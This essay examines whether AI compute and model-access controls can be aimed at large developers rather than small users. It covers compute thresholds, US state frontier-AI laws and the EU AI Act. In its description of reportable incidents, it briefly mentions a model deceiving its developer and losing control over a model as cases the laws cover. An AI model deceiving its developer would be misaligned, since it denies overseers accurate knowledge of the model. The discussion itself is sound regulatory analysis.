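# Can AI compute and model-access controls be aimed at large developers rather than small users?

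## What it means to target a control at large developers

Compute and model-access controls are rules that limit who may train powerful AI models, who may buy the chips to do it, and who may use the finished models. An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. Training is the process in which computers adjust these numbers little by little as they work through data, and for the most capable models it occupies thousands of specialised chips for months. The party that applies a control is called the enforcing body. For some controls this is a government. For others it is a cloud provider, which rents out computing power from its data centres, or the AI company that owns the model.

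Supporters of compute and model-access controls often promise that the rules will bind only a few giant companies. In this debate, a large developer is a company that can pay for the biggest training runs of its day, though the exact threshold varies by law. A small user is an individual, academic group, start-up or ordinary customer working far below that scale.

The promise to target large developers combines two claims. The technical claim is that an enforcing body can tell large developers from small users. The political claim is that it will apply the rule to the strong as readily as to the weak. Evidence for one claim does little to support the other. For example, a speed camera can photograph every number plate equally well even if officials let well-connected drivers avoid their fines.

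### Targeted and blanket controls

A targeted control puts duties only on those above a stated threshold, such as a number of chips, an amount of revenue or an amount of computation. A blanket control applies to everyone in a class, whatever their size or the risk they pose. A rule that requires every buyer of a certain chip to have a licence is a blanket control, even if its drafters had only the largest buyers in mind.

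Any threshold will catch some people who are harmless and miss some who are dangerous, which lawyers call being overinclusive and underinclusive. Heim and Koessler note in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that a low threshold risks the first mistake and a high one the second, and that nobody knows precisely how much risk comes with a given amount of computation. Specialised tools can need very little computation, so a size test can miss them. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law-journal article by Pistillo and colleagues, gives the example of MegaSyn, a drug-discovery program. After researchers reversed its usual aim so that it would generate poisons instead of avoiding them, it produced tens of thousands of candidates in less than six hours. Anyone who targets by size has to rely on other laws to cover such tools.

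Adding a second test to a compute threshold can reduce the risk of covering too many models or too few, but it somewhat increases the opposite risk. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* traces this tradeoff through successive versions of a California bill that the governor vetoed. A rule that applies to models meeting either the compute threshold or a capability test also covers cheap models that perform like expensive ones. Requiring models to meet both the compute threshold and a cost test exempts any model that has become cheap to train, however much computation went into it.

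Helen Toner and Timothy Fist described a related choice that came up in workshops held by two research centres, CSET and the Center for a New American Security, with academics, civil society and industry. Regulators could set a very high threshold and use extra criteria to add models below it, or they could cover many models from the start and give companies ways to exempt themselves. The two designs might end up covering the same firms. But the second requires every company that wants out to seek an exemption, which is easier for a company with a legal department.

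### Four places where size shows

An enforcing body can observe scale in chip transfers, data centres, cloud customers' accounts, or the use of finished models.

Chip sales are the earliest of these. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Sastry and colleagues, argues for governing compute on the grounds that a small number of companies dominate key steps in making AI chips and that physical objects are far easier to withhold than data or algorithms. Officials can learn from sales records how many chips a buyer took. Because chips differ in speed, they are commonly counted in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 processors that would supply the same computing power. Sales records don't show what the buyer does with the chips or who receives them if the buyer passes them on.

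A data centre full of such chips is hard to hide because it draws so much electricity. An inspector who finds one knows how much computing its owner could do, but not what the owner uses it for. Heim and Koessler point out that possessing a cluster doesn't necessarily mean training a large model, since the same machines can also run finished models for the public. A data centre may also serve either one large customer or many small ones.

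The cloud account gives a closer view because providers already bill by the chip-hour, and chip-hours convert into total operations, as Pistillo and colleagues observe. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) divides the provider's checking work into verifying identity, classifying the customer's job, and accounting for the compute used. Verifying identity is the core of a know-your-customer check, a duty familiar from banking that requires a seller to establish who a buyer is and sometimes what the purchase is for. These checks are weak against a customer who splits one large job among several providers, because each provider then sees only a medium-sized customer. Toner and Fist cite a precedent in American banking, where banks must report transactions above $10,000 and many people and businesses have responded by breaking large transfers into smaller ones.

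A user's size is hardest to judge at the point of use. A model-access control limits who may use a finished model, and whoever applies it sees accounts and requests but not chips. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) contrasts the large, identifiable customers who commit to long training jobs with the many small, often automated requests that reach a working model. One user can spread requests over many accounts and look like many users. Distillation, which means training a cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one, may look like heavy ordinary use. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, can be used without an account.

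### Why training compute became the usual measure

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, excluding those used to run it afterwards. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute or chips above which a rule applies. Lawmakers in America and Europe have mostly settled on thresholds of $10^{25}$ or $10^{26}$ FLOP.

Heim and Koessler made the first full argument for using training compute as the measure. Much of their argument concerns timing, because a regulator who wants precautions in place during training needs a number before training starts. Developers have to plan and pay for the run, and they can estimate its compute in advance from the model's design and the quantity of data. Capabilities can't be tested until the model exists. Outsiders such as cloud providers can also confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing the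 customer's data or model design, whereas checking capabilities may require access to both.

For small users, the most important property of training compute is that it tracks cost. Heim and Koessler estimate that a run of $10^{26}$ operations costs about $70 million and a run of $10^{25}$ about $7 million. A threshold set in operations is therefore also a spending threshold, and it exempts students and small firms without anyone having to decide who qualifies as one. It is also fairly hard to evade, because using less compute with the same methods produces a worse model. A threshold based on benchmark scores would be easier to evade, since a developer can deliberately lower a score with little effort.

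Compute's link to danger is weaker. More training compute correlates with fewer errors in a model's predictions, fewer errors with greater abilities, and greater abilities with greater possible harm, but none of these correlations is tight. Heim and Koessler call compute "a very crude proxy for risk" and would use it only as an initial filter, to decide which developers must notify the government and test their models. They would base most later decisions on the test results. That seems the right use for a crude measure, since mistakenly requiring a report does less damage than mistakenly imposing a ban. *Legal Considerations* also warns, citing Goodhart's Law, that a measure stops measuring well once people aim at it.

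A fixed compute threshold also becomes less accurate over time, in two ways. First, it can miss capabilities it used to catch. Pistillo and colleagues cite research finding that better algorithms contribute the equivalent of doubling the compute budget every nine months. At that pace, a capability that needed $10^{26}$ FLOP needs a tenth as much after two and a half years, which may put it below the threshold. Second, the threshold starts to cover developers with less money. Heim and Koessler quote a doubling of AI chips' operations per dollar every 2.1 years, which cuts the price of a given run tenfold in about seven years. Lowering the threshold fixes the first problem but worsens the second, and raising it does the reverse.

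Ansari's newer and deeper objection is that developers increasingly get better answers by spending more computation each time the model runs, through repeated attempts or longer reasoning. He suggests that an ability that would take $10^{26}$ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only $10^{24}$ in a system that spends more computation on each answer. These figures are illustrative, and he still thinks thresholds are useful as a pre-screen. But if he is right, some of the computation that regulators want to monitor has moved from training runs, which few parties conduct, to everyday use by millions.

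### How far apart the two groups stand

The gap between a large developer and a hobbyist can be estimated from chip speeds. NVIDIA lists the H100, a widely used data-centre chip, at 1,979 trillion operations a second in BF16, a number format common in training. According to an earlier NVIDIA datasheet (2024), such speeds assume sparsity, a shortcut that skips over zeros, and are half as high without it. Ordinary training seldom uses the shortcut, so the relevant peak is about 989 trillion. Chips also spend time waiting for data and for one another. If they achieve 40% of the peak, a reasonable working assumption, each H100 performs about $4 \times 10^{14}$ FLOP a second.

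Ninety days contain about 7.8 million seconds. The number of chips needed to reach $10^{26}$ FLOP in that time is

$$\frac{10^{26}}{(4 \times 10^{14}) \times (7.8 \times 10^{6})} \approx 32{,}000.$$

At their maximum rated power of 700 watts each, those chips alone draw about 22 megawatts. Together they run for about 69 million chip-hours, which costs about $125 million at the rental price Heim and Koessler assume, $1.80 per chip-hour. Their own estimate of $70 million would require the chips to run at over 70% of peak, so it is probably too low, but a small user could not afford either amount.

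The RTX 5090 was Nvidia's top gaming card in 2025. According to an Nvidia white paper, it can perform 209.5 trillion operations a second in the same format, without sparsity. At 40% of that speed, one card would need about 38,000 years to perform $10^{26}$ operations. Its predecessor, the RTX 4090, would need about 48,000. If a thousand RTX 5090 owners pooled their cards and lost no speed in connecting them, they would need about 38 years.

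With a threshold this high, the technical claim is very secure, at least for training, because nobody reaches the threshold by accident or with home equipment. The claim weakens quickly as the threshold drops. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, since revoked, set a separate threshold of $10^{23}$ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. A single server with eight H100s, which a university department can own, reaches that total in about a year. Pistillo and colleagues counted more than 200 models above $10^{23}$, up from two in 2017. Heim and Koessler were unsure whether compute thresholds make sense in biology at all, partly because so many parties would fall within them.

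### The worry about who gets caught

This arithmetic does not constrain the official who applies the rule. Critics of AI regulation fear that rules written for large developers will in practice burden those least able to resist, while well-connected firms get exceptions. A firm is well-connected if it has access to officials or unpublished rules that its competitors lack.

*Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, by the forum writer 1a3orn, uses short stories to illustrate the fear that AI regulation will favour large companies over small groups. In one story, a small group wants computing power for a harmless experiment on how models work internally. A safety agency repeatedly refuses without explanation, while approving huge requests from leading AI companies and defence contractors. Nobody takes a bribe, and one character guesses that officials regard the big firms as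 national assets, that the application forms suit big firms' requests, and that the firms have known the government for years. In another story, a law forbids training above a certain number of FLOP without a licence. The law wipes out the useful open-weight models and leaves a few companies with a monopoly, which they gained by promising safety.

The post presents these as archetypes more than predictions, and its invented dialogue isn't evidence about real agencies. For the story about favoured firms, it does offer a real parallel in American environmental review, where it claims exemptions speed up oil and gas projects but not many similar renewable ones. The mechanism is still plausible. *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues more generally that governments have incentives to protect small, well-organised groups at everyone else's expense. Toner and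 Fist, who favour some regulation, also list capture by powerful incumbents among the dangers.

In the LessWrong comments on *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, one reader answered that supporters of regulation know it often goes wrong but think a world without it would be worse. That may be so, but it is an argument for having rules and leaves largely open whom they will affect. In the same discussion, AI researcher Richard Ngo said he had seen little writing by supporters on how regulatory capture, in which regulated firms come to steer the regulator, might undermine their aim of reducing catastrophic risk.

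How much room there is for favouritism depends on the design of the rule. A published threshold leaves officials little to decide, because a company either used $10^{26}$ operations or it did not. Officials have much more discretion when they can grant licences and exemptions or move the threshold, which Pistillo and colleagues expect developers and politicians to try to influence. But the best remedies for a crude threshold rely on this discretion. Heim and Koessler want regulators to update the threshold, examine each model above it, and exempt companies whose models turn out to be safe. Each step makes the rule more accurate if officials apply it honestly, but also gives well-connected firms another chance to seek favourable treatment.

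A control can thus succeed on the technical claim and fail on the political one, or the reverse, and we can't tell which from its text alone. It helps to ask whom its drafters meant to catch, whom it caught, how the enforcing body could tell the two groups apart, and what that body stood to gain, in money, market position or political favour, from the way it applied the rule.

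## American state laws that add a revenue test to a compute test

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law meant for large developers that measures size by training compute and revenue. A company that trains a general-purpose model with more than $10^{26}$ operations has a few duties, and it has many more if its annual revenue is also above $500 million.

California passed the first of these laws, SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 29, 2025. It took effect on January 1, 2026. DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025) predicted that it would be the broadest public transparency law for AI developers in the United States.

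New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, but only after the legislature agreed to revise it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the revised version, which closely follows California's law, on March 27, 2026. Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the three laws together amount to a national standard, because developers of the most advanced models will offer those models in these states as well as everywhere else. A developer therefore couldn't avoid the laws by moving its head office to another state.

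Lawmakers said openly which companies they wanted to regulate. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), includes a legislative finding in favour of tracking the most advanced research "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". In remarks printed by the Daily Herald, Illinois Governor JB Pritzker warned against letting "a handful of actors" escape accountability at ordinary people's expense.

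### The two thresholds

The three laws share most of their definitions. A foundation model is a model trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, including those used for later modifications such as fine-tuning (training a finished model a little further to adapt it). A frontier developer is anyone who has trained a frontier model or started to. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, are controlled by it, or have the same controlling owner.

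Because a foundation model has to be general, a specialised chemistry or biology program falls outside all three laws, whatever its training compute.

The first version of New York's act, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), used a spending test instead of a revenue test. It applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training frontier models. The amended text is in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and the Illinois text is in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

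| | California SB 53 | RAISE as first passed | RAISE as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Over $10^{26}$ operations | Over $10^{26}$ operations costing over 100 million dollars, or distilled from such a model for over 5 million | Over $10^{26}$ operations | Over $10^{26}$ operations |
| Money threshold | Revenue over 500 million dollars | Over 100 million dollars spent on compute for frontier models | Revenue over 500 million dollars | Revenue over 500 million dollars |
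| Duties above the compute threshold alone | Basic report on each model; incident reports within 15 days; no false statements about risk; whistleblower protection | None | Basic report on each model; incident reports within 72 hours; no false statements about risk | As in amended RAISE, plus whistleblower protection |
| Further duties above both thresholds | Published safety framework; risk assessments; regular summaries of risks from internal use | Published safety protocol; safeguards; incident reports within 72 hours; no release at unreasonable risk | As in California, plus registration and fees | As in amended RAISE, plus a yearly outside audit |
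| Start | January 1, 2026 | 90 days after becoming law | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties in 2028 |
| Maximum fine, large developers only | 1 million dollars per violation | 10 million dollars, then 30 million | 1 million dollars, then 3 million | 1 million dollars, then 3 million |

New York's amendments made the law much less strict for the biggest companies. They cut the maximum fines by 90% and removed a ban on releasing any model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which the bill defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* adds that the final law lacks the outside audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts. Illinois included both in its own law a few months later.

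A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that only just qualifies as large, and 0.005% for one with revenue of $20 billion. For the larger company, a fine of that size matters mainly because of the publicity.

### Above the compute threshold but below $500 million

Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) stresses that a frontier developer with revenue under $500 million still has to publish a report with each new model. This short report gives the company's website, a way to contact the company, the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Only large developers have to add summaries of their risk assessments.

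The smaller developer also has to report critical safety incidents. These include losing control of a model or having its parameters stolen, if someone is killed or injured as a result. They also include a model deceiving its developer, outside a test designed to provoke deception, in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. If people are in imminent danger, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority.

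However, all three laws allow fines for breaking these duties only against large frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer that conceals an incident breaks the law, but the attorney general can't fine it under that law. All three laws leave other legal remedies in place, so an attorney general might be able to act against it in another way. In California, employees who work on the risk of such incidents can also sue a frontier developer of any size for retaliating against them, and a court can order the developer to stop and to pay their legal fees.

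The developers in this middle group are hardly small in the ordinary sense, since crossing the compute threshold costs about $125 million in rented chips by the earlier estimate. The revenue test therefore only separates wealthy developers from wealthier ones, and the compute threshold provides almost all the protection for small users.

### Four hard cases

A laboratory could raise $3 billion from investors, spend $500 million of it on training, and sell nothing. Under the current laws it would be a frontier developer but not a large one, because investment isn't revenue. It would need no safety framework and, in Illinois, no audit. New York's original law would have treated it as a large developer. Under the affiliate rule, the full duties would apply if a technology giant owned a controlling stake in the laboratory, because the giant's revenue would count, but not if several venture funds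 held minority stakes worth just as much. The laws also use the previous calendar year's revenue, so a laboratory whose sales rose sharply in January would keep its lighter duties until the next January, by which time it might have trained and released another model.

This seems to me the worst failure of the revenue test, because the laboratory can build the most capable models of its day and could easily afford the paperwork.

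A bank that fine-tunes an open-weight model may have revenue far above $500 million, so whether these laws cover it depends on how they count compute. If the original model took more than $10^{26}$ operations to train, the bank's version is also a frontier model, because the total includes the original training run. In California and New York, a frontier developer is someone who "has used, or intends to use" that much computing power on the model. The natural reading is that the bank must have used it itself, which it hasn't. Illinois omits those words and defines a frontier developer as a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications", which include the original run. A court could still hold that fine-tuning isn't training in the relevant sense. But if it read the words literally, a bank that spent a few thousand dollars adapting a model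 would need a safety framework and an annual audit.

Some evidence suggests that New York meant to leave responsibility with the original developer. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reproduces a memorandum in which Hochul wrote that if the original developer reports an incident involving a model modified by an unaffiliated third party, it may describe the limits of its knowledge in the report. That would make little sense if the third party had taken over the duty to report.

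No version of these laws covers a small firm that distils a strong model. New York's first text counted a distilled model as a frontier model once its compute cost exceeded $5 million, but it imposed duties only on large developers, which had spent more than $100 million. A small firm that spent $6 million on distillation would have made a frontier model but had no duties under the text. The distillation clause would have mattered mostly for big companies that distil smaller models from their own large ones.

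The current laws have no such clause. A distilled model is usually a new model, so the compute used to train the stronger model doesn't obviously count towards its total. Even if it did, a small firm would have only the lighter duties. California's legislators knew about this gap. They found that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may require more legislation.

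Few universities could pay for a run of $10^{26}$ operations. One that did could also meet the revenue test, because large research universities, especially those with hospitals, often take in well over $500 million a year. California has no exemption for them. New York exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state for academic research, along with Empire AI, a state research-computing consortium. Its original exemption had no geographical limit, so the amendments removed protection from universities elsewhere whose models operate in New York. Illinois has no academic exemption, but it defines a "person" as an individual, a business or another nongovernmental organisation. A private university such as Northwestern may therefore fall under the law, while the University of Illinois, a state institution, arguably doesn't.

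### What should count as large

These cases depend mostly on which measure of money lawmakers choose. The first measure was training cost, used in California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024 and Governor Newsom vetoed that September. The bill would have required developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations to write safety plans and take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, report that the most common criticism of the bill was that falling prices would bring more and more ordinary models under it. Legislators responded by amending the bill to cover only models that cost at least $100 million in compute to train.

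The amendment's $100 million test would have exempted larger training runs as computing got cheaper. New York's original law had the same test for each model. If operations per dollar keep doubling every 2.1 years, the $125 million run in the estimate above will cost less than $100 million in about eight months and would then fall outside that law. New York also left the calculation to the developer, which had to assess the cost "reasonably" from average published cloud prices and count only the final training run.

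A more serious objection is that a strong model may not have needed an expensive training run. Shortly after the veto, OpenAI released o1, which had learned through trial and error to reason at length before answering. Ball and Ramakrishnan report disagreement about whether SB 1047 would have covered it. They think the bill almost certainly would not have covered the smaller o1-mini, although it beat many leading models at coding and mathematics. A defender of cost tests could reply that such cheap models tend to come from companies that have also paid for expensive ones, so a law can use the expensive models to identify the company and then cover its cheap ones too. New York's distillation clause tried to do this, but it would have missed a cheap model developed without the use of an expensive one.

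Andreessen Horowitz, a powerful venture-capital firm, supports a revenue test. It has a direct interest because it invests in AI start-ups, which often spend heavily for years before they sell much. There are still good reasons to use one. A company knows last year's revenue before it starts a training run, and outsiders can check the figure against accounts and tax returns without learning anything about how the company builds models. Falling chip prices also don't affect a revenue threshold.

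The obvious objection to a revenue test is that it misses a laboratory with $3 billion and no sales. Supporters of the current laws can answer that the laboratory still has to report incidents, so officials would know about the worst ones. I find this answer weak because no fine backs the duty. California could still change this, since its Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions. For large frontier developers, the stated aim is to cover those that are "well-resourced", which describes this laboratory. The department must also consider whether developers can tell in advance if the law applies to them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Those criteria favour revenue, so they may conflict with the aim.

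Ball and Ramakrishnan would base regulation on the company. They suggest that duties might begin once a company's yearly spending on AI research and development, or on compute, reaches a certain level. They estimate that five to ten American firms build the most advanced systems, and note that American law already regulates whole companies in banking and insurance, where risky products also change quickly. Ball wrote the paper before joining the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and both authors stress that the views are their own.

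Ball and Ramakrishnan base much of their case on the difficulty of defining training compute. Developers often train models on data generated by other models, and legislators must decide whether to count the computation used to generate it. They must also decide whether to count repeated work twice when a training run fails and restarts from a saved copy. If future models keep learning while in use, training might never end. Developers also used to spend roughly 99% of training compute on the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text, but by 2025 industry observers estimated that the later stages took 10 to 20%. Ball and Ramakrishnan claim only that these questions have many possible answers and that each state may choose its own. The example of the bank in Illinois suggests they were right to worry, because a few missing words may be enough to make a company a frontier developer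 in one state but not in another.

A company's budget is a poor guide to danger. A carmaker that spends heavily on self-driving research might exceed the threshold without ever training a general-purpose model, while a small developer that relies on distillation would stay below it. AI research budgets are also hard to define, since someone has to decide which engineers' salaries count. Ball and Ramakrishnan in effect answer that a rough test is good enough for their purpose. They want regulation mainly to help the public and officials understand frontier risks while those are still uncertain. They also want it to cover matters that no single model reveals, such as how a company guards secret algorithms or watches for sabotage by insiders. They leave room for other rules on models and uses. Given these aims, covering some companies unnecessarily is tolerable if the duty is to disclose, but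 much less so if it is to obtain a licence.

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an August 2026 blueprint for a federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), combines a compute test with a spending test. It would cover a developer that has trained or begun to train a model with at least $10^{26}$ operations and has spent at least $100 million on training AI models in the past year. This handles most of the hard cases better than a revenue test does. It would cover the rich laboratory, though it would still miss the distiller. It would exclude the university with hospitals and the bank because neither spends enough on training, and the bank would be excluded however a court reads the word "trains".

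The blueprint's weakness is that a developer must meet both conditions. The law wouldn't cover a company that reached frontier capabilities with less than $10^{26}$ operations, even if it spent billions. It would also stop covering a company a year after it trained one enormous model and then stopped training, even if the public still used the model. ARI would have the regulator review the compute threshold at fixed intervals and eventually replace it with a workable definition based on capabilities. It also proposes that the law expire after nine years unless Congress renews it. The expiry date would limit how long a bad definition could last, but letting the regulator change the threshold would bring back the risk of favouritism.

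If I had to choose among these tests, I would choose compute combined with yearly training spending. Revenue is easier to verify, but a revenue test exempts some developers who could clearly handle the duties, and it can cover organisations whose wealth has nothing to do with AI.

### Who enforces the laws, and who gains

SB 53 doesn't require developers to register or to tell the state how much compute they have used. In practice, a developer identifies itself by publishing the required documents. New York and Illinois also require large frontier developers to file a statement of who they are and who owns them. Each state publishes a list of those who have filed, and failing to file costs $1,000 a day. The state can check a company's revenue fairly easily, but the evidence of its training compute is mostly in its own records and those of its cloud provider. From 2028, Illinois's auditors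 will see much of this evidence, but only at companies that already count as large. Firms could therefore stay just below a threshold, as firms in other regulated fields have done.

The enforcers have modest financial stakes. In New York and Illinois, large developers pay fees that cover the cost of running the programme. An agency makes no profit from adding another developer, but the companies already paying gain because their shares fall. In Illinois, fines go into a fund connected with the attorney general's office, which may give that office a small reason to sue. Only large developers can owe these fines, so any such incentive applies only to the companies lawmakers promised to target.

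The companies have more to gain from the content of the rules. Each large developer writes its own safety framework, and the state can fine it for departing from it. ARI complains that the state laws don't guarantee an adequate framework. A cautious company that makes detailed promises may therefore face more legal risk than a careless one that promises little. California and New York legislators also acknowledged that major developers had already adopted such frameworks voluntarily, so the laws partly make those companies' existing practice mandatory. This doesn't show that the companies wrote SB 53. The California Legislature's analysis of the bill, *Artificial intelligence models*, names three advocacy groups as its sponsors: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project.

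Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each published a blueprint for national legislation, according to ARI. A federal law could free them from many of the state requirements. California and New York may accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule in place of their own incident reporting. Illinois would accept it in place of the entire act if the federal rule also required independent audits.

California's law gives a more direct advantage to well-connected firms. It does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with the terms of a contract between a frontier developer and a federal body. A company with a contract to sell its models to the federal government might therefore escape a state duty that still binds a competitor without one. The word "strictly" should keep the exception narrow, but the public may never see the contracts on which the exception depends.

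Outsiders will have trouble judging how evenly California enforces SB 53. Only the attorney general can seek a fine, which requires a civil lawsuit. A lawsuit would normally leave a public record, but a decision not to sue leaves none. Incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law. Starting in January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish yearly summaries of them, but these will be anonymized and aggregated, so readers won't be able to tell whether officials treated one developer more leniently than another.

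## The European compute threshold and how its coverage grows

The European Union's AI Act sets a compute threshold at one-tenth of the American states' level and has no revenue test. The Act, which entered into force in August 2024, applies its strictest rules for AI models to general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The European Commission, the EU's executive, describes this as the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at any given time, or from others with an equivalent impact. The provider of such a model, usually the company that develops it and puts it on the European market, must test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure, wherever the company is based.

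The threshold for this class is $10^{25}$ operations. By the earlier estimate, a training run of that size costs about $12.5 million in rented chips, which a well-funded start-up could pay. A lower threshold of $10^{23}$ operations, or about $125,000, indicates whether a model counts as general-purpose. Providers of models above only the lower threshold have lighter duties, mainly to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

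### How Article 51 works

A model can enter the systemic-risk class in two ways. It can have "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models, or the Commission can decide that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. For the first route, the law presumes that a model above the $10^{25}$ figure has high-impact capabilities, according to the text in the European Commission's *Article 51*, current to July 2026.

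Providers must work out for themselves whether their models cross the threshold. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Developers budget their compute in advance, so the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) call for an estimate before the main training run starts. The guidelines allow an error of up to 30%, so a provider that honestly reports $8 \times 10^{24}$ operations may have used slightly more than $10^{25}$.

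To rebut the presumption, the provider sends its arguments with the notification. It bears the burden of proving that the model falls short of the most advanced ones, for example with benchmark results or forecasts of them. Promising safeguards doesn't help its case, because the Commission regards safeguards as a way to fulfil the duties. The duties apply while the Commission considers the arguments. If it accepts them, the model leaves the class, though the Commission can reverse its decision if the facts change substantially or the provider misled it.

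Rebuttal should become easier for smaller developers over time, because the Commission doesn't treat "most advanced" as a fixed level. Suppose a company trains a model with $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations in 2028, when the leaders use a hundred times as many. The company could argue persuasively that its model is no longer near the frontier, but it would still have to notify the Commission, assemble the evidence and wait. This process favours companies with legal departments, as does the exemption design that Toner and Fist described.

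The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The criteria in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XIII* cover impact as well as capabilities, so a model trained with little compute can qualify. The provider of a designated model may ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

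Finally, the Commission can change the threshold itself through a delegated act, a secondary rule that doesn't require a new law. Article 51 requires it to do this when necessary to reflect the state of the art, but the Commission decides when that is. In July 2026 the threshold was still $10^{25}$.

### Companies that modify someone else's model

The Act doesn't specify when a company that fine-tunes another company's model becomes the provider of the result. Under the Commission's guidelines, this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If the original was a systemic-risk model, the modified one is too, and the company that modified it takes on the full duties. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes such cases as exceptional.

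This rule protects the bank in the Illinois example much better than Illinois law does. If the original model took $10^{26}$ operations to train, the bank would have to spend roughly $40 million on fine-tuning before it became a provider. However, the guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

When a large developer keeps its training compute secret, a smaller company that modifies its model can become subject to a provider's duties sooner. A modifier that doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it must use a third of the general threshold instead, or about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ operations for a systemic-risk model. If the original took $3 \times 10^{26}$ operations, a modifier that knew this could use $10^{26}$ before becoming a provider. One that didn't know and couldn't estimate the figure would reach its limit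 after a thirtieth of that, at a cost of about $4 million.

Another awkward case arises when a company builds on a model just below the threshold. The guidelines count the compute already spent on any weights (trained parameters) that a developer builds into a new model. If a company adds $3 \times 10^{24}$ operations to an $8 \times 10^{24}$ model, it has used more than a third of the original compute, and the total of $1.1 \times 10^{25}$ exceeds the threshold. That company would then be the only one with systemic-risk duties, even though it did the smaller part of the work.

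### How many models will cross the threshold

EU negotiators agreed on the Act in December 2023. By the end of that year, four models had crossed $10^{25}$, according to a database of AI models kept by the research organisation Epoch AI. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) used this database to forecast how many there would be by the end of 2028.

They first projected that the world's total AI compute would grow about 4.1-fold a year. This rate is a weighted average of two estimates, 3.4 and 6.3, and they acknowledge that the weights are subjective. They then assumed that training released models would take 40% of the total in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. To divide this compute among models of different sizes, they extended a pattern from 2017 to 2023, when about 90% of training compute went to models within a factor of ten of the year's largest. They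 let the largest model's share vary, mostly between 5% and 50%, and ran the simulation 1,000 times.

The table gives their median forecasts, with 90% intervals in brackets. The first two columns of counts are cumulative, and the last includes only models released that year.

| End of year | Above $10^{25}$ | Above $10^{26}$ | Within a factor of ten of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
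| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

A threshold set relative to the largest training run would cover about 15 new models every year, while a fixed threshold would cover more each year than the year before.

A rough calculation shows why. Let $T$ be all the compute spent on training in a year. The models within a factor of ten of the largest share about $0.9T$. Suppose the largest uses $0.16T$, near the middle of Kumar and Manning's range on a logarithmic scale. If the models in this group are spread evenly on the same kind of scale, their average size is 39% of the largest. The number of models in the group is then

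$$N \approx \frac{0.9\,T}{0.39 \times 0.16\,T} \approx 14.$$

$T$ cancels out, so the number doesn't depend on how much the industry spends. A fixed threshold, however, covers more new models each year, because the largest run grows tenfold about every 1.6 years at the forecast rate. Each tenfold increase brings in the next group down, whose models are a tenth of the size and share about a tenth of the compute, so there are again about 14 of them. The number of newly covered models should therefore rise by eight or nine each year. Kumar and Manning's medians imply a similar pace, with 22 new models above $10^{25}$ in 2025, then 32, 40 and 48 over the next three years.

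These figures count models, so a developer that releases five large models counts five times, and the 165 models could belong to far fewer firms. The forecast also includes models that their developers may never offer in Europe. It could also be too low, because the database contains only notable models and the forecast leaves out companies that become providers by modifying a model. Kumar and Manning checked their method by applying it to 2020 to 2023, and the real counts all fell within their 90% intervals. This is weaker support than a test on new data would give, because they had used data from the same years to build the method.

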